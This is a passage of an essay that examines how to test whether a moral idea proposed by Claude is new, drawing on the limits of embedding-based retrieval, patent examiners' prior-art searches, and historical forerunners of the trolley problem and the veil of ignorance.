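These figures also explain why ColBERTv2 processes only 100 chunks. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a new embedding model, notes that the storage for this kind of comparison grows with the number of tokens. A 384-number vector for each of 4.6 trillion tokens would take 3,500 terabytes before compression. For now, a search at this scale has to use one vector per chunk to choose which passages to examine more closely.

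### How a forerunner can slip through

A single vector has to represent everything in a chunk. Suppose a long article on feeding tubes mentions in passing that children have a right to make mistakes. The vector for the chunk containing that remark will mostly reflect feeding tubes, so a search for the remark may rank the chunk below thousands of others about children's rights in general.

Davydov and colleagues studied part of this problem using 9,518 documents. They picked a sentence of 50 to 150 tokens near the middle of each document and moved the chunk boundaries so that the sentence fell in different places within its chunk. The chunk containing the sentence typically remained the closest match to it. Its ranking was somewhat worse when the sentence came late in the chunk, and in the worst position it dropped by one place on average.

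This is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the sentence apparently competed only against the 4 to 14 other chunks of its own document. A drop of one place among 14 could correspond to a very large drop among 9 billion. The query also repeated the sentence word for word, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone else has expressed the idea differently.

The model's answer can have the same problem. The first stage runs one search for each complete text, so a two-sentence idea in a long reply has little influence on which chunks come back. Claude's comment on the bioethics essay discussed Chambers's test, its own limits and the ethics of assent, so a search with the whole comment would probably return passages about AI and bioethics. An investigator would do better to write out the proposal alone, in two or three sentences, and search with that.

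The search for nearby vectors can also miss relevant passages. Comparing a query with 9 billion vectors one at a time is slow, so search programs commonly sort the vectors into neighbourhoods in advance and search only the few nearest to the query. A passage just over the border of an unsearched neighbourhood won't appear, however similar it is. Engineers measure the share of true nearest neighbours that such a search finds, usually as an average over many queries. A high average doesn't guarantee a good result for a single query. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) examines guarantees for individual queries, which are still a research topic.

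Compressing an embedding model, by storing its own numbers less precisely, is another source of small errors. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) reports that between 13 and 22 per cent of the top ten results changed, but at moderate compression nearly all the results that dropped out were irrelevant. Relevant documents disappeared in large numbers only under extreme compression. On this evidence, moderate compression is a minor problem compared with dilution.

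Davydov and colleagues also checked whether 100 candidates were enough. Most of the chunks that ColBERTv2 moved to first place had already been in the top 20, and those ranked between 90 and 100 seldom rose to the top. The researchers conclude that a longer list would have changed little. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find something similar to each text. But the check can't show whether a forerunner was ranked 5,000th, because ColBERTv2 reranked only the top 100.

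### How close is close enough

Similarity comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide what a given score means. Davydov and colleagues interpret scores by comparing them with a human baseline, so the result depends on the texts they choose for it. When they replaced the TruthfulQA baseline with a different set of approved human answers, the scale of the scores changed. The main trends held, but the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2 went from being less novel than the smaller one to being more novel.

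For a moral idea, the choice would be harder. Reddit arguments about parenting and articles in a bioethics journal would give different medians, and Claude's proposal has something in common with both. A more serious flaw in the baseline is that most new writing expresses old ideas, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the ideas in a text are new. Davydov and colleagues treat human text from outside the corpus as known to be novel, and say that in theory it should show no similarity. Pairs of passages that experts agree make the same moral point would be a better standard, if the experts could agree on enough of them.

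Single scores are unreliable. One mathematics problem asks how long a car at half of 60 miles an hour takes to cover 480 miles. Two versions of SmolLM2 answered, in almost the same words, that 60 divided by 2 is 30 and 480 divided by 30 is 16 hours. One solution scored 1.31, which the method rates as less novel than human writing, and the other scored 0.73, which it rates as more novel. Davydov and colleagues say that their scores are for comparing groups of outputs, not for judging individual ones. The method therefore can't be used to check whether standing-to-be-wrong is new, because that requires judging a single output.

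They did compare the scores with human opinion. One person picked the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers, and agreed with the scores 83 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but one judge's choices cannot show how much people would differ. The judge also went by impression, without knowing what the corpus contained.

To exclude nonsense, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers, except in a rewriting task, where they required some overlap with a reference text. The correctness filter let at least one doubtful case through. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. The tuned model warned that gum can cause a blockage and that it's best to avoid swallowing it. The researchers counted this as correct and listed it among their examples of high novelty,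 with a score of 0.51. The answer that swallowing gum is not harmful scored 4.88, so the method rated the answer that departed from the reference as more novel.

The study's closest equivalent to a filter for moral claims is a check of open-ended writing. The researchers read 50 outputs from each SmolLM2 model and removed the incoherent ones, between none and eight per model, and the trends stayed the same. Readers could screen moral proposals this way, but they would only catch gibberish. A fluent proposal that rests on a confusion about what assent means would pass, and the confusion might raise its novelty score.

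### What one vector can't retrieve

Some of the limits are mathematical. Weller and colleagues asked how many dimensions vectors need for a search to be able to return any group of k passages from a corpus of n, with each passage in the group scoring clearly higher than all the others in the corpus. Every group needs its own query vector. Because the scores must differ by a clear gap, the query vectors for different groups can't be too close together. A space with few dimensions has room for only a limited number of well-separated directions, just as a ball has room for only a limited number of pins an inch apart.

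Counting the directions gives a minimum for the number of dimensions, d:

d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of groups of k passages, and γ is half the required gap in scores. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a corpus of 10 billion passages needs at least 90 dimensions for every group of 10 and at least 809 for every group of 100. Vectors of 384 numbers meet the first minimum but not the second. These minimums are also optimistic. In a small experiment that adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, pairs from 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the formula's minimum is 4.

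This limit may matter less to a person tracing a moral idea, who doesn't need every possible group of passages and may need only one passage. With k set to 1, the same formula gives just 10 dimensions for a corpus of 10 billion. According to *AdaWidth* (2026), the vector length needed to find a single relevant document grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, if other documents become exponentially less likely to outrank it as vectors get longer. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Weller and colleagues in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proving that logarithmic growth is also enough to get nearly the widest gap in scores that any number of dimensions would allow. This helps explain how vectors of about 1,000 numbers can work on billions of passages.

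Yet real embedding models do fail, sometimes on very easy tasks. In the full version of their test, Weller and colleagues used 50,000 profiles and 1,000 questions, each with two right answers. Less than 20 per cent of the right answers appeared in the best embedding models' top 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect, because the questions and profiles used the same words.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) offer the most convincing explanation, which is that models give queries the wrong vectors even when better ones would find the right passages. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 sets of documents, these ideal vectors could retrieve more than 95 per cent of what they should. The vectors the models produced rarely retrieved 50 per cent on average,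 and often less than 25.

One of their sources, a benchmark called BRIGHT, tests something fairly close to finding forerunners. Its questions often share few words with the documents that answer them. In one part, the task is to take a programming puzzle and find others that depend on the same technique, much as one might look for moral arguments that apply the same reasoning to different cases. After extra training on some of the questions, two models retrieved 96 and 98 per cent of the right documents for those questions, but 15 and 25 per cent for new questions of the same kind. Although these are not moral texts, there is little reason to trust a model to recognise a shared argument in ethics if it can't recognise a shared technique in programming.

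More training may not fix this. Wikum and colleagues designed a search task that a small neural network could perform perfectly, and proved that a broad class of learning methods would need an exponential number of steps to do better than chance at it. The task is artificial, so the result shows only that such obstacles are possible.

Searches with several conditions are a separate difficulty. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied queries in which a document must meet every condition but can meet each one in various ways. They proved that, for some collections of such queries, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Methods like ColBERT, which use a vector for each token, need far fewer. In tests on 50,000 invented shop products, multi-vector models scored two to ten times as high as single-vector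 models, and about twice as high after both had extra training.

A search for standing-to-be-wrong has much the same form. An earlier statement of the idea must be about children, claim that they are entitled to make mistakes, and separate that entitlement from medical risk. Each part could be worded in dozens of ways. A passage that meets only two of the conditions might look very similar overall and still lack the idea. *NeoMME* rightly warns that mathematical constructions and artificial tests don't show that multi-vector methods perform better on every task, but the result still supports Davydov and colleagues' decision to use ColBERTv2 for the final comparison.

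The weak point in Davydov and colleagues' arrangement is that single vectors choose the 100 candidates that ColBERTv2 reranks. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) adds to earlier proofs that single vectors may need very many dimensions to approximate multi-vector scores. A passage that ColBERTv2 would have ranked first may therefore be missing from those 100. Wikum and colleagues found that longer lists of results contained more of the right documents, though even lists of 100 fell short of what the ideal queries could achieve. Davydov and colleagues needed short lists because they had thousands of texts to process. Someone checking a single moral idea could fetch 10,000 passages instead of 100, repeat the search with several phrasings of the idea, and add the results of a BM25 search before reranking everything.

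## The view that novelty is only presumed until an earlier version is found

Patent offices probably have more practice than anyone else at looking for earlier versions of apparently new ideas. When an inventor applies for a patent, an examiner looks for evidence that somebody made the same invention public first. If the examiner finds none, and the application meets the other requirements, the inventor gets the patent, even though nobody has proved that the invention is new.

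The US patent statute begins "a person shall be entitled to a patent unless" and then lists the earlier disclosures that would defeat the claim. According to the *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, this wording leaves the initial burden with the office, so an examiner who rejects a claim has to give reasons. If we treated moral ideas the same way, standing-to-be-wrong would count as new once a competent search had found no earlier version, but only until somebody found one.

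### What counts as prior art

Prior art is everything that was public before the inventor applied. The European Patent Office interprets this very broadly in *State of the art*, a chapter of its guidelines. A written description, a talk or a public use of the invention can count, in any language, from anywhere in the world and however old. A document is public if people could have learned what was in it and no duty of confidentiality stopped them, even if nobody read it.

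The definition of prior art is broad because a patent restricts everyone else in return for something the public didn't already have. If a Korean pamphlet described the invention in 1920, the public already had it, even if the inventor can't read Korean. Unlike copyright law, patent law gives no rights to someone who independently repeats earlier work. A search for prior art therefore tests only what Boden calls historical creativity.

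The cut-off is the filing date, or the date of an earlier application for the same invention if the inventor can rely on one. Under the previous US law, an applicant could overcome some documents by showing that the invention predated them. The current law ended that, though inventors' own disclosures in the year before filing usually don't count against them.

If an applicant gives the EPO sound reasons to doubt that a document was public early enough, and further investigation doesn't remove the doubt, the examiner doesn't pursue the matter. By that standard, an undated web page about children's right to err would be weak evidence that the idea had appeared earlier.

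### One document or several

The USPTO's *Anticipation* states that an earlier document anticipates a patent claim, and so defeats its novelty, only if that one document discloses every element of the claim, arranged as in the claim. The EPO's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)* likewise forbids examiners to combine separate documents when they assess novelty. They also can't combine separate examples from one document unless the document suggests doing so.

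A document can disclose an element of a claim without mentioning it. In an exercise from the USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), a claim requires enough indomethacin to stop the body making prostaglandins. An earlier document by Martinez describes using the drug to reduce inflammation, and a document by Henley establishes that the drug does this by blocking prostaglandins. Martinez's document anticipates the claim without Henley's explanation, because anyone who used the drug as Martinez describes would already have been blocking prostaglandins.

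Broad patent claims are easier to defeat than narrow ones, because a single earlier example of anything they cover is enough. The earlier document must tell a skilled reader how to make the invention, but it doesn't have to show that the invention works. Likewise, an earlier text that states a moral idea could show that the idea isn't new, even if the text defends it poorly.

An invention that no single document anticipates can still be obvious or, in the terms of European law, lack an "inventive step". To judge this, the examiner may combine documents and ask whether a person of ordinary skill would have arrived at the invention from them. According to the EPO's *Combining pieces of prior art*, having to add more than one document to the closest one may be a sign of inventiveness.

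In patent terms, Claude made a concession about obviousness when it called standing-to-be-wrong a recombination. The proposal could still be novel if no earlier author had combined the same familiar ideas.

### How an examiner searches

The USPTO's *Search like an examiner*, a training presentation, uses the example of a mousetrap in which a mouse enters an upper compartment and passes an ultrasonic sensor. One trapdoor shuts the mouse in, and another opens into a lower compartment. The examiner first splits the claim into its elements: a body with two connected compartments, an entrance, a place for bait, two trapdoors, a sensor, and a circuit that moves the second trapdoor when the sensor signals. The claim mentions only "a sensor", so an earlier trap with a different kind of sensor could still show that the claimed trap isn't new.

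Next, the examiner lists synonyms for each element. "Rodent" becomes "mouse", "mice", "vermin" or "critter", and "trapdoor" becomes "false floor". The search program can require these words to appear in the same sentence, paragraph or document. An examiner may begin by looking for one document that describes the whole device. The presentation calls this a "home run" and warns that such a search rarely succeeds and isn't comprehensive. The examiner can instead start with traps for any kind of animal and gradually add details.

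Word searches are rarely enough. Patent offices give every patent document codes for its subject matter, so an examiner can read through everything under a code, whatever words the documents use. One of the presentation's possible codes for the mousetrap covers alarm systems, where someone thinking only about mice might never look. The examiner also checks the inventor's other patents and publications and follows the references in related documents. These often suggest new words and codes, which the examiner then searches.

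Under the EPO's *Search strategy*, an examiner stops searching when the chance of finding anything more relevant is very low compared with the work involved. According to the EPO's *Learning path for patent examiners* (2024), a search is probably complete if different queries keep leading to the same documents and further changes add only noise. It is probably incomplete if the application has already been published but doesn't appear in the results. The *Learning path* also lists running out of time as an acceptable reason to stop. The EPO's *Scope of the search* acknowledges that a search can't always be fully complete, because every retrieval system is imperfect.

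US examiners must also record their searches. The USPTO's *File Wrapper* requires the exact queries, the databases, the date and the examiner's identity. One sample entry notes that the examiner had checked a set of references "except for Greek patent to Kam", so a later searcher would know to begin with that patent. The record is meant for anyone who later has to judge how strong the patent is, especially in court.

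### How often the first search falls short

People can challenge a patent after an office has granted it, so there are figures on how well these presumptions of novelty hold up. *Why most patents are invalid* (Henkel and Zischka, 2015) analyses the validity rulings of Germany's Federal Patent Court from 2010 to 2012. The table compares the paper's figures with three other sets. Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office* covers formal objections to European patents. JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* (2025) and the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) cover final decisions by the US Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

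| Where and when | Fell completely | Fell in part | Survived | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Federal Patent Court, 2010–2012 | 45% | 33% | 22% | Henkel and Zischka |
| EPO oppositions, 2023 | 38% | 32% | 30% | Wilson Gunn |
| US board, October 2024 to September 2025 | 65% | 19% | 16% | JD Supra |
| US board, October 2025 to March 2026 | 61% | 19% | 20% | USPTO |

(The US rows count only the claims that the board ruled on. In the latest period it refused to hear 458 of 875 petitions, and those don't appear in the percentages.)

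Patents that end up in court may be unusual, so Henkel and Zischka tried to estimate what would happen to active patents picked at random. They used interviews with 15 lawyers, patent attorneys and judges, a survey of 320 practitioners and a statistical analysis of the rulings. They concluded that random patents would do no better. About 47 per cent would be completely invalidated, and 82 per cent would be at least partly invalidated. They think the main reason is prior art that the patent office hadn't seen, because a challenger can spend much more time and money searching than an examiner. The journal version of the study, *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019), also identifies incomplete searches as the main cause.

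The USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) also supports this view. Inter partes review is the main procedure for challenging a patent before the US board. In 93 per cent of the findings against a patent, the grounds included at least one document that the examiner had not had. Of the US patent documents that challengers were the first to cite, 47 per cent were outside the area an examiner could reasonably have searched. Examiners could presumably have found the other 53 per cent, but missed them.

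A patent can be invalidated because several documents together make the invention obvious, and the 93 per cent figure counts any case in which at least one of those documents was new. The share of these inventions that had a complete forerunner may therefore be lower. Some patents are also invalidated for reasons unrelated to prior art. In the *UPC Fact Check* (2025) by Bardehle Pagenberg, a law firm, more than 40 per cent of revocations by Europe's Unified Patent Court were for adding material that the original application didn't contain. Such revocations can't inflate the US figures, because inter partes review may rest only on earlier patents and printed publications, as the PTAB Litigation Blog explains.

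Patent offices also judge their own work much less harshly. According to the EPO's *Quality dashboard* (2025), auditors found wrong assessments of novelty or inventive step in 6.5 per cent of the files they sampled in early 2025, down from 7.9 per cent in 2023. Internal auditors probably search less hard than a company that stands to lose a market, which may explain much of the gap.

Even two competent searches for the same invention can differ a good deal. Britain's patent office (UK IPO, 2013) compared its searches with the European Patent Office's for 315 pairs of equivalent applications. The two searches were equally good in 36 per cent of pairs, and one was significantly better in about 22 per cent, split evenly between the offices. British staff did the grading, so the even split is less reliable than the finding that the searches often differed.

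A later correction can restore a claim of novelty as well as defeat it. Bardehle Pagenberg's *Current revocation rates in German patent nullity proceedings* (2021) covers 115 appeals that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided from 2018 to 2020. The court changed about 46 per cent of the rulings, and about 83 per cent of those changes favoured the patent owner. Similarly, someone who claims to have found an earlier statement of a moral idea may have misread it.

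### AI in patent searches

The EPO now uses AI at the start of a search. Its chief operating officer, Aledo Lopez, describes a tool called PreSearch in *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*. The tool runs several methods at once and merges the results into one ranked list. Some methods look for distinctive words or collect documents that applicants and other offices have cited. Others compare embeddings, follow chains of citations, or use a language model to turn the claims into search terms. The EPO translates documents into English before computing their embeddings, so that language differences distort the comparison less. *Will the "Human in the Loop" please stand up?* (2026), a report on a patent searching conference, notes that examiners often have an AI-generated list of documents before they open an application.

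Aledo Lopez credits the tools with broader coverage and better citations but gives no figures for recall. He is also describing his own office's product, so this is weak evidence that PreSearch finds documents that examiners used to miss. The British comparison suggests a fairer test, in which people search the same inventions with and without the tool, and graders judge the results without knowing which search produced them. For someone tracing a moral idea, combining methods is probably the most useful part, since a forerunner that embeddings rank too low might still turn up in another author's references.

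### A moral claim, element by element

An investigator has to write standing-to-be-wrong as a claim before searching for it as an examiner would. The claim might describe a way of deciding on a child's medical treatment in which the child is formally entitled to make mistakes, and the entitlement extends in stages to more serious ones. Doctors would judge the entitlement separately from clinical risk and reconcile the two judgements openly.

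The next table applies this claim to two imaginary documents. One is a parenting book that urges parents to let children make bigger mistakes as they grow. The other is an article arguing that adults with intellectual disabilities have a right to make bad medical choices, that doctors should assess this right separately from the danger of the choice, and that they should record any decision to override the choice as a loss.

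| Element | Other wordings to search for | Parenting book | Article on adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's medical treatment | paediatric, minor, young patient, assent | Children, but not medicine | Medicine, but not children |
| Formal entitlement to make mistakes | right to err, freedom to fail, bad choices | Only as advice | Yes |
| Extends in stages | as she matures, by degrees, growing freedom | Yes | No |
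| Separate from clinical risk | regardless of danger, whatever the stakes | No | Yes |
| Open reconciliation | record the override, acknowledge the loss | No | Yes |

Neither document contains the whole proposal, but the two together do. An examiner would then ask whether an ordinary bioethicist would have thought of combining them. Perhaps one would have, since both are about people whose judgement others distrust, but bioethicists could reasonably disagree.

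The answer also depends on how much of the proposal is claimed as new. If the claim covers only the idea that children should be free to make mistakes, the parenting book shows that it is not new. Claude's criticism of assent needs a separate search, because an earlier author could have made the same criticism and proposed a different remedy.

Examiners sometimes search for the problem an invention solves, particularly when the invention is hard to describe. An investigator can likewise look for authors who complained that a child's refusal never constrains anyone, then read what they proposed. The investigator can also apply the EPO's warning sign by checking whether the search returns an article on children's assent that they already know is in the corpus. If it doesn't, failing to find an earlier version is little evidence that the idea is new.

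The rule about unstated elements is harder to apply to moral ideas. If an author wrote that maturity alone should decide how much say a child has, it seems to follow that clinical risk should not affect it, even if the author never mentioned risk. But no test can confirm what an author was committed to in the way a laboratory can confirm what indomethacin does. A generous enough reader could find standing-to-be-wrong in almost any defence of children's freedom.

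### Where the parallel fails

Unlike a patent claim, a moral idea has no official text and no file showing every amendment. If someone finds an earlier version, the idea's defenders can say they meant something narrower, and a critic can describe the idea so broadly that many earlier texts count as versions of it. Writing the claim down before searching helps, but two careful people could still write different claims from the same reply by Claude.

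Moral writing also lacks the order that examiners rely on. The EPO's *Effectiveness and efficiency of the search* explains that a search's success depends on the order in a collection, which comes from words, subject codes and shared citations. A training corpus consists mostly of web pages that nobody has coded by moral argument, and many of them cite nothing. Library subject headings might bring together books on children's consent, but not every passage that separates a child's standing from clinical risk. Embeddings can group passages by meaning, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

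With no filing date to set it, the cut-off for earlier versions depends on the kind of novelty being tested. If the question is whether the idea was new to humanity, the natural cut-off is the day the model gave its answer. If it is whether the model could have learned the idea from its corpus, the cut-off is the day the builders finished collecting the text. An essay published between those dates would count against the idea being new to humanity, but wouldn't suggest that the model learned it from the corpus. Pages written after the answer shouldn't count, since they may be copied from it.

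The most serious difference from patent law is that nobody is paid to find earlier versions of moral ideas. A patent holder's rivals have money at stake, and some private companies offer bounties for prior art, which the USPTO's *MPEP 1700* forbids the office's staff to pursue. Even so, most patents are never challenged. According to Wilson Gunn, rarely more than about 5 per cent of European patents are opposed, and Yelderman (2019), in *Prior Art in Inter Partes Review*, counted only 283 US patents invalidated in inter partes review over 12 months.

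Hardly anyone loses money if Claude gets undeserved credit for an idea about children's assent, so a moral idea could be presumed new for decades because nobody looked again. Mathematicians, by contrast, have searched older papers to check results that AI companies announced as new. How strongly an empty search supports the presumption depends on how likely the search was to find an earlier version if one existed. Anyone who calls a moral idea "presumed new" should therefore publish the wording they searched for, the collections and languages they covered, and the date they stopped.

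## The view that moral ideas almost always have forerunners

Some people presume the opposite, that any sensible moral idea has a forerunner. They can appeal to the long history of moral debate and to two arguments, one from philosophy and one from the sociology of science.

### Whether a moral concept can be wholly new

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (1999) argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper understanding of concepts they already have, such as justice or compassion. She reasons that an idea has to make sense to people before it can change their minds, so if a reformer relied on a totally new moral concept, nobody could take it in or pass it on.

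So we can't excuse past societies by saying that the right ideas hadn't occurred to anyone yet. Moody-Adams thinks those societies failed because they refused to examine their own practices. A slave owner, for instance, already knew what injustice and cruelty were.

Even if she is right, her argument supports only a weaker expectation, that for any moral idea people can understand, older texts will contain related ideas that use the same concepts. It doesn't show that the moral idea itself has a forerunner, because it is about concepts, and a moral idea is usually a claim that combines several of them. "Entitlement", "mistake" and "risk" are all old, but somebody still had to be the first to combine them into standing-to-be-wrong. The argument also applies only to ideas that spread, while a model's idea may never appear outside one conversation.

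Other philosophers have replied that a concept can be new even if it can be explained in familiar terms. Sexual harassment is an example. From 1969, women in the American women's liberation movement met in small groups to compare their experiences. Many learned that things they had blamed themselves for had happened to the others in similar ways. Naming the pattern let them criticise what, in Gloria Steinem's phrase, had been "just called life". Anyone can explain the concept using older words such as "unwanted" and "power", but a person who knew only those words wouldn't know how harassment typically happens or who usually does it.

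Moody-Adams can answer that a concept like patriarchy only deepens an older one, such as unjust domination. Her critics think people often understand the new concept first and then revise the older one. For example, people first worked out how men could keep power over women without violence, which gave them a reason to stop treating physical force as essential to domination in general.

The critics seem right about concepts, but their reply gives only limited support to claims of novelty. Women had presumably complained about harassment in letters and diaries long before it had a name, and a search by meaning might find those complaints. Both sides accept that a concept with no connection to existing ones would not catch on.

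The critics describe another kind of progress that needs no new concept. Someone may believe that making animals suffer is unjust, but recognise factory farming as unjust only after watching a documentary about it. Claude's criticism of assent is similar. Most people would agree that a right that never constrains anyone isn't much of a right, and Claude applied that thought to children's assent. That application could be new even though the thought is surely old.

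### Repeated discovery in science and ethics

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton points to thousands of recorded cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries, sometimes at the same time and sometimes years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such cases in 1922. Merton argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

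Merton's own hypothesis had a similar history. Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and editorial writers at the London *Times* had all reached it, and Francis Bacon had stated some of its main parts about 350 years before Merton.

A list of 150 repeated discoveries shows that repetition is common, but not how common, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Merton suggested comparing rates of repetition in the physical and social sciences. Nobody appears to have measured the rate in ethics.

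Ideas about some moral questions probably have many old forerunners. Thinking about lying, killing or a child's disobedience takes no special tools, and people have always paid attention to them, so Merton's conditions were met thousands of years ago. Other questions depend on recent inventions. Nobody could have asked whether a child may keep a feeding tube visible before feeding tubes existed, although someone might have asked the same thing about a crutch.

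The comparison with science is also imperfect because scientists who study the same thing can check their results against it. Two ethicists may agree because they share an intuition, and if they disagree, no experiment will settle the disagreement. We might therefore expect ethicists to repeat one another's starting points more often than their conclusions.

### Earlier versions of the trolley problem

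In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers usually credit the problem to Philippa Foot, who described such a tram in a 1967 article on abortion. Morandín-Ahuerma (2020), in *Trolleyology*, instead credits two German jurists, Karl Engisch and Hans Welzel. At least two other early versions exist, one by Frank Chapman Sharp, who put it in a questionnaire for students at the University of Wisconsin, and one by the Talmud scholar Avrohom Yeshaya Karelitz.

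| Author and date | Who can divert the danger | Who is at risk | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 1905 | A railway switchman | His own child, or a larger number of people | What should he do? |
| Engisch, 1930 | A railway switchman | Some people, or a great many in a collision | Does the purpose justify the act in law? |
| Welzel, 1951 | A railway switchman | A group of track workers, or a full passenger train | Is he criminally liable for the workers' deaths? |
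| Karelitz, early 1950s | Anyone able to deflect an arrow | One person, or many | Is this like handing someone over to be killed? |
| Foot, 1967 | The driver of a runaway tram | One worker, or five | Why may he steer towards the one, when a judge may not frame an innocent man? |

Engisch's version is a single sentence in a thesis on intention and negligence. In Welzel's fuller version, a wrongly set switch sends a goods train towards a passenger train standing on the line. Both men wanted to know how criminal law should treat the switchman. If the idea is simply that someone might divert a train to kill fewer people, it was at least 62 years old when Foot wrote about it.

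Foot introduced her tram driver for comparison with a judge who can stop a riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She first compared the judge with a pilot who must choose where to crash, then replaced the pilot with a tram driver to make the cases more alike. The rioters hold five hostages, so in both cases one person's death would save five. Foot asked why we readily say the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at framing the innocent man. She argued that the corruption of justice isn't the whole explanation, because it would still seem horrifying if a private individual killed an innocent person and passed the victim off as the criminal.

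One possible answer is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes causing a death you foresee from aiming at a death as part of your plan. Foot considered this answer but preferred one based on the difference between a duty not to harm people and a duty to help them.

Karelitz, best known as the Chazon Ish, had already made much the same comparison. In Sefaria's English version of *Chazon Ish on Sanhedrin #25*, he contrasts handing over one person for others to kill, which is an act of cruelty, with deflecting an arrow, which is an act of rescue in which one person dies only "by chance, indirectly". In *How Halakhah Differs from Philosophy in Solving the Trolley Problem* (Mosaic, 2017), Moshe Koppel takes this to be a rule about whether a death is the direct result of an act or collateral damage from a defensive one. Karelitz was more tentative, writing only that it is possible to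 argue for the distinction.

David Edmonds still explains the difference in a similar way in the New Statesman (2025). If the person on the side track escaped in time, you would be delighted, but if you push a man off a bridge to stop the tram, your plan depends on the tram hitting him.

So Karelitz's commentary is a forerunner of both Foot's scenario and the contrast for which philosophers remember her. Foot mostly added method. She made the numbers equal, removed a feature that might have explained the difference, and used the result to test a general principle that people were applying to abortion. Koppel gives a reason to value this kind of work even when nearly everyone shares the intuition. A stated rule can help when people have no clear intuition, such as about a diversion that saves five people but kills four.

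Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem* that she first asked why a driver may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person to save five patients. In 1985 she replaced the driver with a passer-by near the switch. Sharp, Engisch and Welzel had already put someone at the switch, but in their versions this was a railway employee doing his job. Whether Thomson's passer-by is a new idea depends on how much it matters that a stranger has no duty to be involved.

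### Choosing without knowing your place

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they knew nothing about their own class, talents or values. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they can't choose principles that favour themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of an impartial moral viewpoint back to David Hume's "judicious spectator", with later versions by Adam Smith, Immanuel Kant and Henry Sidgwick. The more specific idea of choosing a society without knowing your place in it also came before John Rawls. According to Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), it is usually credited to two economists working independently, William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953.

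Vickrey needed only one paragraph. He imagined someone choosing which economy to join, with an equal chance of ending up in the position of each of its members. A rational chooser would then compare economies by the average value of the incomes in them:

W = (u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)) ÷ n

Here n is the number of people, x₁ to xₙ are their incomes, and u measures how much the chooser values an income. From 1955 Harsanyi also required the chooser to imagine having each person's tastes, since someone who hates opera shouldn't judge an opera lover's life by their own dislike of it.

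Rawls used a similar device to reach a different conclusion. Suppose three people's positions are worth 10, 10 and 1 in one society, and 6 each in another. Vickrey and Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first, because its average is 7 rather than 6. Rawls refused to assign probabilities, and his principle for economic inequalities favours the worst-off, so it selects the second. This simplifies Rawls, who puts basic liberties first and compares resources such as income rather than well-being. He also replaced one person's judgement with an agreement among all members of society. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) pointed out that his own theory was older and argued that Rawls's rule would lead to absurd decisions.

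The case fits Merton's account well. Vickrey and Harsanyi both relied on a theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. Vickrey's paragraph appeared a year later.

Objections to a forerunner may not apply to the later idea. Critics have long objected to the assumption that not knowing your position means you have an equal chance of being in each one. This objection applies to Vickrey and Harsanyi but not to Rawls, who used no probabilities. Someone who found Vickrey's paragraph and applied its critics' objections to Rawls could easily misjudge him.

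### Chambers's examples, and Claude's

Chambers's own examples of innovation have forerunners too. In his Hastings Bioethics Forum essay, he says that scholars "revived" casuistry, so that idea was old by his own account. Narrative theory existed before anyone used it in ethical analysis, so the innovation was to apply it in a new field. Questioning whether deafness is a disability is the best candidate for a new idea, but it disputes the limits of an existing concept, as Moody-Adams would expect.

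If these are the standard, Chambers's test can't require an idea with no forerunners. A model might pass by reviving a forgotten argument at the right moment, provided it identified what needed correcting without being told.

The forerunners that Claude named for standing-to-be-wrong also need checking. One was "dignity of risk", the principle that people with disabilities should be free to take ordinary risks. The other was the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future", which protects choices that a child will be able to make as an adult. Dignity of risk is close in spirit to Claude's proposal. Feinberg's right could count against it, since a child's mistake may close off options that the adult would have wanted. Neither principle, as usually stated, requires doctors to judge a child's standing separately from clinical risk.

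### Why famous ideas are a poor sample

The trolley problem and the veil of ignorance are among the best-known ideas in modern moral philosophy, so they are poor evidence about moral ideas in general. *When the Arrow Came before the Trolley* (2018) searches thousands of years of Jewish literature for treatments of questions that two philosophers had discussed in 2014. Morandín-Ahuerma went back to the Germans half a century after Foot's article. Few scholars would look for forerunners of a thought experiment that everyone else had ignored, and one who found none would have little to publish.

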